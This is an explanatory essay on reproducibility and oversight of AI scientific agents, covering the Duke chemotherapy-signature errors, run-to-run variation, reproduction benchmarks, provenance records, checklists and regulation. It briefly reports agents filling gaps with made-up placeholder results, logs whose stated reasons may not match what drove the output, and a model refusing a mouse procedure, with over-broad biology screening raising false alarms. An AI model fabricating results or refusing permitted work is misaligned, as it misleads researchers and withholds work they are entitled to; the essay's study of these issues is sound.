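In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They took a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines, picked the ones most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They then used a model built on those genes to classify patients' tumours.

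Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, examined the method because colleagues there wanted to use it. The published description had too little detail to follow, so they worked backwards from the posted files and figures. They call this forensic bioinformatics in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009).

The posted file for the drug doxorubicin had 144 columns of numbers and no sample names. To identify the 22 cell lines among them, Baggerly and Coombes worked out how the Duke team had transformed the numbers, did the same to the public cell line data, and matched all 8,958 rows. They found that the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed. One line in the "sensitive" group had a name that stood for resistance to the drug. Reversing the labels turns a predictor's AUC of 0.80 into 0.20, and doctors using it would tend to give the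 drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

The other 122 columns were patient samples, but only 84 of them were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team then posted a corrected list, which had 95 entries for 80 distinct samples. Six of those samples were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

The gene list for another drug, cisplatin, was shifted by one row, so each set of measurements carried the neighbouring gene's name. After shifting the list back, Baggerly and Coombes reproduced the published figure exactly and matched 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were for DNA repair genes, which the Duke group had singled out as evidence that the signature made biological sense. Two of those four were for probes that were not on the chip that had produced the data.

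In a supposed validation in breast cancer patients, the laboratory had run all the samples from one treatment group on a different scanner, so the effects of the scanner could not be separated from those of the treatment. The reported AUC for the best drug was 0.943, but the closest reconstruction gave 0.348. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

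By then a trial was using the signatures to assign lung cancer patients to cisplatin or pemetrexed, and the pemetrexed labels were reversed too. In 2010 Duke stopped its trials based on the signatures, and in January 2011 the authors retracted the original paper. Several related papers were retracted around the same time. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in the research, which Potti neither admitted nor denied. Honest mistakes therefore don't explain all of the problems, although outsiders can't easily distinguish them from falsified data when nobody can rerun the analysis.

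### What agents add to the problem

Ordinary software is already hard to preserve. Dunn and colleagues cite an attempt to install 98 published omics tools, 28% of which could not be installed. Agents make preservation harder if the analysis needs the language model to run.

Dunn and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could rerun the published analysis from raw data to results without calling a language model. Suppose a column for sex contains "male", "M" and "male (from freezer 3)". An agent could write a script to tidy the column, which anyone could then read and rerun. If it instead reads the column and types out a clean version, repeating that step requires the same model.

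The company that runs the model may change or withdraw it. The software around the model, which controls the model's input and which tools it can use, changes even more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a new release almost every day. A model with published weights is a safer choice for repeatable work because others can keep a copy, but an exact rerun may also depend on hardware and settings.

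Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, because most models generate text partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully solve this. Small numerical differences in how computers process requests can still change a word, and later steps build on that word.

The same literature search can also return different papers in June than in March because the database has grown, and an agent may phrase its queries differently each time. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave three very different answers to one Ebola query.

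An agent can write more code than anyone will read. At 300 lines an hour, reading the 42,000 lines from an average Kosmos run would take 140 hours. Much shorter programs also need reading. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) describes a University of Virginia researcher's first use of the software, which wrote a few hundred lines of code for an analysis of endangered species. A quick look revealed choices the researcher probably wouldn't have made.

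### How much repeated runs disagree

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting ten times each on one data analysis task. Repeated runs of the same combination could give substantively different results.

*BIABench* measured how much results vary between identical runs by giving six agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, three attempts at each of its microscope image tasks. In 40% of agent-task pairs, the best and worst attempts differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Variation between identical runs was six times as large as variation between agents, so a laboratory that compares two agents on one run each may mostly be measuring random variation between runs. When the three attempts disagreed, the longest was the best in 20 of 70 cases, about what picking at random would achieve.

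Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, asked 30 agents, ten each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to plan a repeat of a published study of how glucose affects toxin genes in the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. The agents produced 18 different plans, and only one agent's plan matched the published method. This was partly because the original paper did not specify its reference genome or which samples went into the statistical model.

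Three of the agents then carried out their plans. All three found the study's main effects, a fall in one toxin gene's activity and a rise in another's. But aligning the data to the genome of a related bacterium missed a third active toxin gene, which that relative lacks. The main conclusion was fairly robust, but the full list of toxin genes depended on the choice of reference genome, which a reader might never notice.

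Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times and looking at the spread of results. A few runs are not enough to show that an agent is consistent. If it reaches one conclusion 70% of the time and the opposite conclusion 30% of the time, three runs will all agree 37% of the time, and ten runs about 3%. Runs can also agree on a wrong answer, as GPT-5.5's consistent errors on virus queries showed.

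### Agents that repeat published studies

Agents can also help by checking other people's work, which is usually too slow and thankless to do routinely. Three recent benchmarks measured how well agents do this. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, used 20 papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. *ClaroAI-Bench* used a wider range of biomedical papers. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, gave agents raw data from 20 biology studies and asked them to reproduce the main intermediate and final results.

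| Benchmark | What the agent had to reproduce | Success | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,190 separate claims | 77% | Missing or revised data |
| *ClaroAI-Bench* | 33 computational papers | 61% | Restricted data or code |
| Koch and colleagues | 138 tables and other outputs | 48% for the best of 13 models | Very large datasets, long chains of steps |

These rates are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues' agent had the whole paper, including the numbers it was trying to reproduce, so it could tell when it was getting close. Koch and colleagues gave their agents the methods but not the results.

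Liu and colleagues sorted the 420 claims that their agent failed to reproduce by cause. About 60% failed because data were unavailable or had changed. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its main releases in 2022, so nobody can now rebuild some of the older patient groups exactly. Another 11% failed because the paper did not fully specify the analysis, and 7% because the original software was unavailable. The agent's own mistakes caused another 11% of the failures (48 claims), which is only about 2% of all the claims it attempted.

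Agents working from raw data caused more of their own problems. In Koch and colleagues' tests, the worst attempts tended to stop early or get stuck repeating a failed step. Some agents filled the gaps with made-up placeholder results, as also happened in Shaked and Nagisetty's tests. Scores averaged just 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data. *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), an earlier attempt on Alzheimer's studies, found that models often failed because they lost track of variables they had already defined, even when the code was correct.

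Papers often leave out a detail that changes the results. Baker and colleagues repeated a study of how a mould responds to an antifungal drug, and at two time points they missed 34% and 42% of the genes that the original had reported. They then noticed that in the original spreadsheet each gene had the same average value in all four comparisons. This suggested that the original analysis had used one model fitted to all 30 samples, whereas Baker and colleagues had fitted four separate models. When they switched to a single model, which the original methods section could have specified in one sentence, the number of genes came within about 1% of the original.

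Liu and colleagues also tested robustness. For the 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced, it changed one analytical choice at a time and flagged 55 findings that seemed to change in an important way. Experts reviewed ten of these flags, dismissed nine and wanted to look further at one. This is encouraging for the papers, but it also means that most of the flags were probably false alarms. The test was fairly undemanding, since it covered only findings that had already reproduced and changed only one choice at a time, whereas the agents in Miao and colleagues' study could change several together.

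### A provenance record, item by item

Suppose an agent analyses gene activity in tumours from 120 patients, 48 of whom responded to a drug, and produces a 15-gene signature that predicts response. A useful provenance record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which genes predict response?", with AUC as the measure, written down on March 3 | Whether the goal changed after the results came in |
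| Instructions | Every prompt, plus two attached papers | What hints the agent had |
| Raw data | Source, download date and checksum of each file | Whether they have the same data |
| Samples | 120 unique names, each marked "responder" or "non-responder"; four exclusions, with reasons | Duplicates, swapped labels and convenient exclusions |
| Code | Scripts that run from raw data to signature | How the team got each number |
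| Environment | A container with all the software | Whether a different software version changes the result |
| Model | Name, exact version, agent software, settings and time of each call | Which system made the choices |
| Searches | 31 queries, with dates and saved results | What the agent could have read |
| Analyses tried | All 46 models, including the abandoned ones | How much searching lay behind the best score |
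| Human decisions | Who approved the exclusions and chose the final model, and what they had seen by then | Whether the results influenced the choices |
| Signature | Gene names, weights and cut-off, with "high score = likely responder" | Whether it works in new patients |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A container packages a program with the other software it needs.

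Recording the exact input file matters because the dataset a study cites may not be the one it used. A demonstration of Paper2Agent, a system that turns published methods into agents, cited a reference set of 5,613 mouse brain cells. Baker and colleagues reproduced its output almost to the last digit, but only with a 1,000-cell sample that came with a software tutorial. The demonstration had run the method accurately but on the wrong data. With the full set, the correlation between predicted and measured activity of one gene rose from 0.09 to 0.26.

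The samples row would have exposed several of the Duke errors. After that case, Baggerly and Coombes' group began writing labels as words, because a 0 and a 1 are easy to swap. It also began including the analysis code in most of its reports, so that a colleague can regenerate every number. The best test of a record is whether someone who did not work on the study can use it to rebuild the signature on a different computer.

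### What current tools log

Some scientific assistants now keep much of this record automatically. Kosmos provides links to notebooks, and Claude Science keeps output histories that include the code, software environment and a plain-language description for each figure. According to Anthropic, a second agent also looks for wrong citations and for numbers it can't trace.

When an AI agent runs tools on Galaxy, a free public platform for biological analysis, the server records every input, setting, tool version and intermediate file, and the agent cannot edit that record. Baker and colleagues, some of whom work on Galaxy, used the record to spot an agent analysing bacterial data with a program designed for organisms whose genes contain introns, which bacterial genes generally lack. They had the agent switch to a faster program, which gave very similar results.

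Packaged instructions for agents, often called skills, may help too. A skill that has the agent run a fixed script will usually give the same result, but one that has the model read and filter the data itself may not. *Agentic genomics* argues that an agent with a skill follows the same procedure every time, which is too optimistic as a general rule.

A complete log makes a claim easier to check, but someone still has to check it, because the claim can be false. Kosmos generated a hypothesis that a genetic variant near the end of the gene SOD2 disrupts a binding site for a small regulatory RNA, and linked it to the analysis behind it. When Mitchener and colleagues checked, they found no such site predicted at that position in current databases.

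Logs are also weak evidence of why an agent did something. Dunn and colleagues point out that a model's written reasons may not match what drove its output, so the commands it ran and the files it produced are more reliable evidence. A log also covers only the session that someone chose to keep. A researcher could run an agent ten times, delete nine sessions and publish a complete record of the tenth. To prevent this, a laboratory could log every session on a server that the researcher cannot edit, and report the number of sessions.

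### Two checklists, DOME and REFORMS

Reporting checklists specify which of these details authors should publish. DOME (2021) covers supervised machine learning in biology, and REFORMS (2024) covers machine learning in any science. Kapoor and Narayanan, who counted the papers with data leakage, helped write REFORMS.

| | DOME | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four headings: data, optimisation, model, evaluation | 32 items in eight sections |
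| Data | Source, size, and overlap between training and test sets | Source, quality, and whether the sample suits the question |
| Leakage | Part of the data heading | A section of its own |
| Reproducibility | Availability of data, software and settings | Code, data, computing environment and a script that regenerates the results |
| Scope of the claim | Mostly how well the model performs | Also which populations the claim covers and where it may fail |

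Researchers using DOME to report the 15-gene signature would state whether any patient appeared in both the training and test data. With REFORMS, they would also state whether the result should hold in other hospitals. DOME is shorter and fits biology better, although *Interpretation of the DOME Recommendations for Machine Learning in Proteomics and Metabolomics* notes that individual fields still need more specific guidance. REFORMS is the better choice when a paper makes a broad scientific claim.

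There seems to be little direct evidence on how well authors comply with either checklist, or whether complying makes their results more reproducible. *DOME Registry*, which describes a public collection of completed DOME reports, says that authors often overlook good practice. Older evidence suggests that a requirement alone does not ensure reproducibility. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which at the time required authors to deposit their raw data. Ten were impossible to reproduce even in principle. Authors also fill in the checklists themselves, so a reviewer has to compare at least some of the answers with the code.

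Neither checklist was designed for AI agents. The 15-gene study could satisfy both without reporting the prompts, the saved searches or the number of sessions. Most of the questions would not apply if an agent proposed a drug target from the literature alone, without a trained model. Dunn and colleagues do not propose a new standard, because they think lasting ones come from a whole community over time. Until there is one, researchers can attach the provenance record to whichever checklist they use and add a line about repeat runs, such as "ten runs with the same prompt; eight chose at least 10 of these 15 genes".

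## Who should oversee scientific assistants, and how

A provenance record helps only if someone is responsible for reading it. Existing law mostly covers animal and human experiments and the sale of medicines, whether a person or an AI system proposed the work. Few binding rules cover the earlier steps, when an assistant searches databases, analyses data and ranks hypotheses, even though mistakes at this stage can determine which experiments a laboratory runs.

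### A small error that an agent built on

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent working on a routine question about whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. Such an error can affect which tools an agent calls next, what evidence it uses and what it decides.

Suppose an agent confuses two compounds with similar names and finds no record of liver problems. It leaves a liver safety test out of its plan, ranks the molecule first and drafts an order for it. Every later step is reasonable given the first answer, so someone reading the final recommendation would see nothing wrong. *Mozi* (2026), which describes a drug discovery agent, gives a similar example in which the agent starts with a form of a protein that has no role in the disease, making all its later calculations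 worthless. The paper proposes splitting the work into stages and letting the agent continue only when its output passes a quality check.

Counting failed tool calls would not catch an assistant that looks up the wrong compound. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) logs every message and tool call in a test of drug discovery agents, and counts an error when a tool interaction fails or is invalid, for example because of a timeout or badly formed input. By that definition, a successful lookup of the wrong compound is not an error. Some of the chemistry mistakes listed in the review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), such as mixing up units, can also produce a normal-looking result.

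*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, recommends checking the agent's plan, evidence and tool calls as well as its final output. It suggests checking calculations and tool outputs with fixed rules, and factual claims with methods that consider meaning. In the example, a fixed rule could confirm that the compound's database number matches the one the chemist supplied. A person could then read the side-effect record itself.

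Nobody can check every step this carefully. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of a hidden error, a person approving them all would see about 49 sound steps for every bad one, and would probably soon stop reading closely. It makes more sense to check an answer when

q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × V

Here q is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, and L is the loss if it doesn't. The check costs c. f is the chance that it stops a sound answer, and V is the loss from each such delay.

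Suppose 5% of side-effect answers are wrong and a $30 check catches 90% of the errors. The check also wrongly stops 5% of sound answers, at a cost of $500 each. If the next step is a $5,000 experiment, the check prevents an average loss of $225 and costs about $54. If the next step only adds the molecule to a list, and an error would waste $20 of someone's time, the check prevents an average loss of 90 cents. The chemistry agent should therefore stop for a check just before it uses the answer to drop a safety test or order the compound.

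### One hypothesis at five stages

The same reasoning supports making checks stricter as the consequences grow. The table applies such checks to one of Co-Scientist's ideas for liver fibrosis, which is to block HDACs, a family of enzymes that help control which genes are active.

| Stage | General check | Question for the HDAC idea | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the idea | Save the prompt and sources | What did Co-Scientist read? | No approval needed |
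| Spending on experiments | Trace the main claims, search for precedents, define failure | Do these drugs have known liver side effects? | Head of the research group |
| Publication | Share the logs, the code and every result | Does the paper report the target that failed? | Journal |
| Animal work | Repeat the result independently, then seek ethical review | Do the drugs reduce existing scars? | Institution's animal committee |
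| Patient treatment | Review safety data and the trial plan | Could the drugs make bleeding more likely? | Regulator and ethics committee |

In their published study, Guan and colleagues took the idea through the first three stages and reported the failed target. They tested only prevention, so testing it on existing scars would be a cheap way to avoid a pointless animal study. The bleeding question matters because some HDAC inhibitors lower the number of platelets, which help blood to clot, and many people with advanced liver disease already have too few.

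The stages can happen in a different order. HDAC inhibitors are already approved for some blood cancers, so a doctor in the United States could legally prescribe one for liver fibrosis as soon as the paper appeared, without a trial or the regulator's permission. Research on existing drugs should therefore face stricter checks before publication than research on molecules that are not yet available.

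### Research groups and institutions

No general law requires a research group to check an AI system's output before testing it in cells. Authors are responsible for what they publish, but they mostly decide for themselves how to check it. Google DeepMind suggests that graduate students may need to work without agents at times to develop the judgement to use them well. This suggestion is sensible but has not been tested.

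Institutions have firmer duties. In the United States, federally funded research needs approval from an ethics board if it involves people and from an animal committee if it involves vertebrate animals. These committees examine an experiment's risks and whether it is justified. They don't usually rerun the analysis that suggested it, so they can miss an agent's mistake even when they conduct the review properly.

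Some work may never reach a committee. The main US animal welfare law excludes mice bred for research, so a private company that works only with mice and has no federal money may have no federal duty to get approval. *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר* (ynet, 2026) reported in November that, according to the American company Exin Therapeutics, an AI agent had chosen a gene therapy and injected it into the brain of a live mouse with epilepsy. The first model the company tried, from Anthropic, refused because the procedure might harm the animal, so the scientists switched to another.

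A model's refusal cannot replace review by a committee, because users can switch to another model. The refusal may also be wrong, since a model usually cannot tell whether people have properly reviewed an experiment. Institutions could therefore require a named person to approve each animal procedure before an agent can control the equipment.

Committee review can also fail. Duke University suspended its trials of the chemotherapy signatures in 2009, asked outside experts to review the method and then restarted the trials in early 2010. The university had not given those experts a newer critique from Baggerly. Reviewers of an AI-generated hypothesis should therefore receive the raw data and any known criticism directly, rather than a summary from the team whose work they are judging.

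### What developers should disclose

No law seems to require developers to publish how often their scientific assistants are wrong about biology. Kosmos's developers voluntarily published separate accuracy figures for data analysis, literature and interpretation, but the interpretation figure was based on only 19 statements. They would need about 370 independent statements to measure an accuracy near 58% to within five percentage points. Data analyses take longer to check, around two hours each, but a large company could pay for the 400 or so hours needed to check roughly 200 of them, which would give the same precision.

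The figures should describe the complete system, because changing the software around a model can change its performance. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, found that some agents gained as much as 17 points on drug discovery tasks when it changed only this software. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that AstraZeneca's drug design agent became more efficient but made more tool-call errors when the company split it into several agents. Each new language model also required another round of validation, so an error rate is not much use without a version number and date.

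An average error rate also doesn't show which statements are wrong. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* that one invented claim "can invalidate the whole thing". He wants models to identify where they are uncertain, as AlphaFold does by giving a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein. Developers could give each claim a confidence level and publish how often claims at that level prove correct. No one yet knows how to do this reliably for open-ended scientific reasoning.

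Independent testers need access to complete logs and the version customers use, and they need the right to publish without the developer's permission. Google DeepMind supports wider access partly so that outsiders can evaluate agents. It is also paying independent scientists to test hypotheses produced with Co-Scientist. These tests are useful, but a public funder should pay for some of them, because researchers who depend on a company for money and access may hesitate to publish unfavorable results.

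Automated reviewers can check far more text than people can. Anthropic's Claude Science has an agent that looks for wrong citations, untraceable numbers and figures that don't match their code, then corrects the problems it finds. The neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq has used the software to produce about ten literature reviews, many over 100 pages long. One review used to take his team up to two years. Reviewer agents checked the citations, and the team is now working with specialists to improve those agents.

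A reviewer agent would probably miss a mix-up between two compounds if the citation were real and the number matched its source. It may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the report, especially if both use the same model. *VITAL* recommends calibrating automated evaluation against independent evidence and having experts review it periodically. Developers should also log every correction, because a reader who knows that the reviewer fixed ten errors in a report has good reason to suspect that others remain.

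### Protecting unpublished work

Scientists often have to describe their best unpublished ideas to get useful help from an assistant. The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery showed how hard it is to determine afterwards whether a system used those ideas. The problem is more serious now that Anthropic and Google DeepMind do their own biological research, because a laboratory's software supplier may also be its competitor.

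Developers should not train on research conversations or connected files unless the user has explicitly agreed. They should also delete this material on a fixed schedule and keep their own biologists from accessing it. Because customers would find it hard to check these promises themselves, developers should let an outside auditor inspect the access logs. Terms can differ between personal and business accounts, so an institution should decide which accounts its staff may use for unpublished work.

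Keeping data on the laboratory's own computers gives only partial protection. Claude Science leaves large datasets where they are and sends Anthropic's model only the context it needs for each step. That protects most of a patient database, but the context can still include the hypothesis, which may be only a sentence long. Running the model locally avoids this problem, but local models are usually weaker. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* explores this option by training a small model to plan drug discovery tasks.

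A laboratory can also protect its claim to an idea by publishing the checksum of a dated draft before discussing the idea with an assistant. The checksum doesn't reveal the idea. If another group later announces the same finding, the laboratory can release the draft and anyone can confirm that it existed first, though this wouldn't show whether the other group had copied the idea.

### Screening for dangerous requests

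Developers and institutions also need to screen for requests that could help someone cause biological harm. Developers can restrict what a model will answer, and institutions can review hazardous experiments and control access to materials. These checks should run alongside quality checks, because a harmless request can still produce a false hypothesis. Overly broad screening interferes with ordinary research. Anthropic has changed the biology safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 to reduce false alarms that switched users to a less capable model after a biology question. A switch partway through an analysis could affect the result, so the log should record it.

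### Journals and funders

*Nature* and *Science* both introduced rules in 2023 that bar AI systems from being listed as authors and require researchers to disclose substantial use of AI. *Nature* asks for this disclosure in the methods section. *Science* also asks for the full prompt, the tool and its version. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also asks authors to describe any use of AI in data analysis.

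These rules suit a researcher who asks a chatbot one question better than they suit an agent that runs for 12 hours. An author could disclose the prompt and still leave out 45 abandoned models. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code, which would address this, but the old survey of *Nature Genetics* papers showed that a deposit rule can fail when nobody checks the deposit. A journal with limited staff could rerun one central result from each AI-led study and reject papers whose authors can't supply what the rerun needs.

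Funders have concentrated on grant applications. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has refused applications that AI substantially developed, and it accepts no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher. It also bars its reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques. These rules limit the number of proposals and protect confidential applications, but they don't cover how a grant holder should check an agent's analysis. The NIH also requires a plan for managing and sharing data, which helps others check the work, but the plan need not cover prompts or abandoned analyses.

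Funders could help by paying for checks on AI predictions. A grant to test 20 AI-chosen drugs could include money to test 20 randomly chosen ones for comparison and to repeat the experiment in a second laboratory. Google DeepMind wants governments to rent out bench space at public laboratories for testing computational predictions. This would help small groups most, since rich laboratories can more easily meet a requirement for independent tests without such help.

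### Medicines regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed proposal for judging AI evidence about drugs. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), defines credibility as trust in a model's performance in a particular "context of use", based on evidence. The guidance sets out seven steps:

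1. Define the question the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this role.

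Suppose a company testing an HDAC inhibitor used a model to decide which patients could skip blood tests for low platelets. If no doctor reviewed the model's decisions, a mistake could cause serious bleeding, so the company would need strong evidence that the model worked in similar patients. It would need less evidence for a model that only suggested extra blood tests.

The guidance explicitly excludes drug discovery. It would cover a model that produced safety data or trial results for the FDA, but not Co-Scientist's original suggestion of HDAC. It is not binding, and Drug Discovery News listed it in mid-2026 as not yet final. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that changes in the agency's leadership had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The agency does have relevant experience, since the draft reflects more than 500 submissions with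 AI components received since 2016.

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released ten shared principles for AI in drug development. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and adherence to relevant standards, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*. The EMA says they apply from early research onwards, so they cover earlier work than the FDA's draft. But the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes them as principles that companies "can consider", and they are too general for a laboratory to use in deciding how many of an agent's claims to check. The EMA expects them to form the basis of more detailed guidance.

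The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to their output. An agent that a university built only for its own experiments would probably be exempt. Commercial assistants are harder to classify, because many run on general models that the developer also sells for other purposes. The Act requires providers of those models to supply documentation, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. It does not require providers to show that the models' biological hypotheses are accurate.

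Most uses of AI in developing medicines also fall outside the Act's strict rules for high-risk systems, according to *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. A company that sold a gene signature as a test for choosing patients' treatment would probably face those rules, but the research group that first proposed the signature would not.

The FDA plans guidance on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* also reports that a US senator has released a draft bill to give the agency new powers over AI. Neither the guidance nor the bill seems likely to govern how university laboratories choose their cell experiments.

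There is some evidence that binding rules can improve clinical research. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when advance registration of trials became standard, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the results. There is no comparable evidence yet for the FDA's seven steps or the ten principles.

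### Whether the checks should be binding

People who want binding checks argue that voluntary ones fail when they are most needed, because researchers excited about a result have little reason to look for faults. Errors can also spread before anyone runs an experiment. *The War of the Claudes is coming for the rooms* (2026), a guest commentary in BioCentury, calls for auditable AI decisions as companies expand their use of AI in drug development. Mossel goes further and demands full disclosure behind any AI discovery.

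Many scientists, however, see a hypothesis as something to test, whoever or whatever proposed it. A bad idea for a cell experiment usually wastes a few weeks and harms nobody. Approving a model could easily take longer than the experiment, and the model might be out of date by the time it was approved. Google DeepMind wants researchers to choose their own tools "without excessive approvals". The company benefits from wider use, but it makes a good argument that scientists need to use the tools to learn their weaknesses.

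The disagreement depends largely on whether ordinary testing catches errors in time. It often does when someone runs the relevant experiment. Co-Scientist's third liver target failed in a dish, and BenevolentAI's eczema ointment failed in a small trial. But it is much less reliable when people reuse claims without testing them. The cancer microbiome paper gathered hundreds of citations before its retraction, and many of the enzyme model's errors were found because one specialist recognised a wrong prediction. At Duke, patients were already in trials when the university accepted that the method didn't work.

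This evidence favours allowing idea generation and inexpensive cell experiments without outside approval. Binding checks are easier to justify when other people will rely on a result without repeating it, or when a mistake could harm an animal or a patient. For a computational claim, which may never be tested in a laboratory, the check would be a requirement to publish logs, code and raw data. For a drug, someone outside the team would rerun the analysis before the first patient receives a dose. A rerun costs very little compared with a trial, and at Duke it would have exposed the reversed labels.
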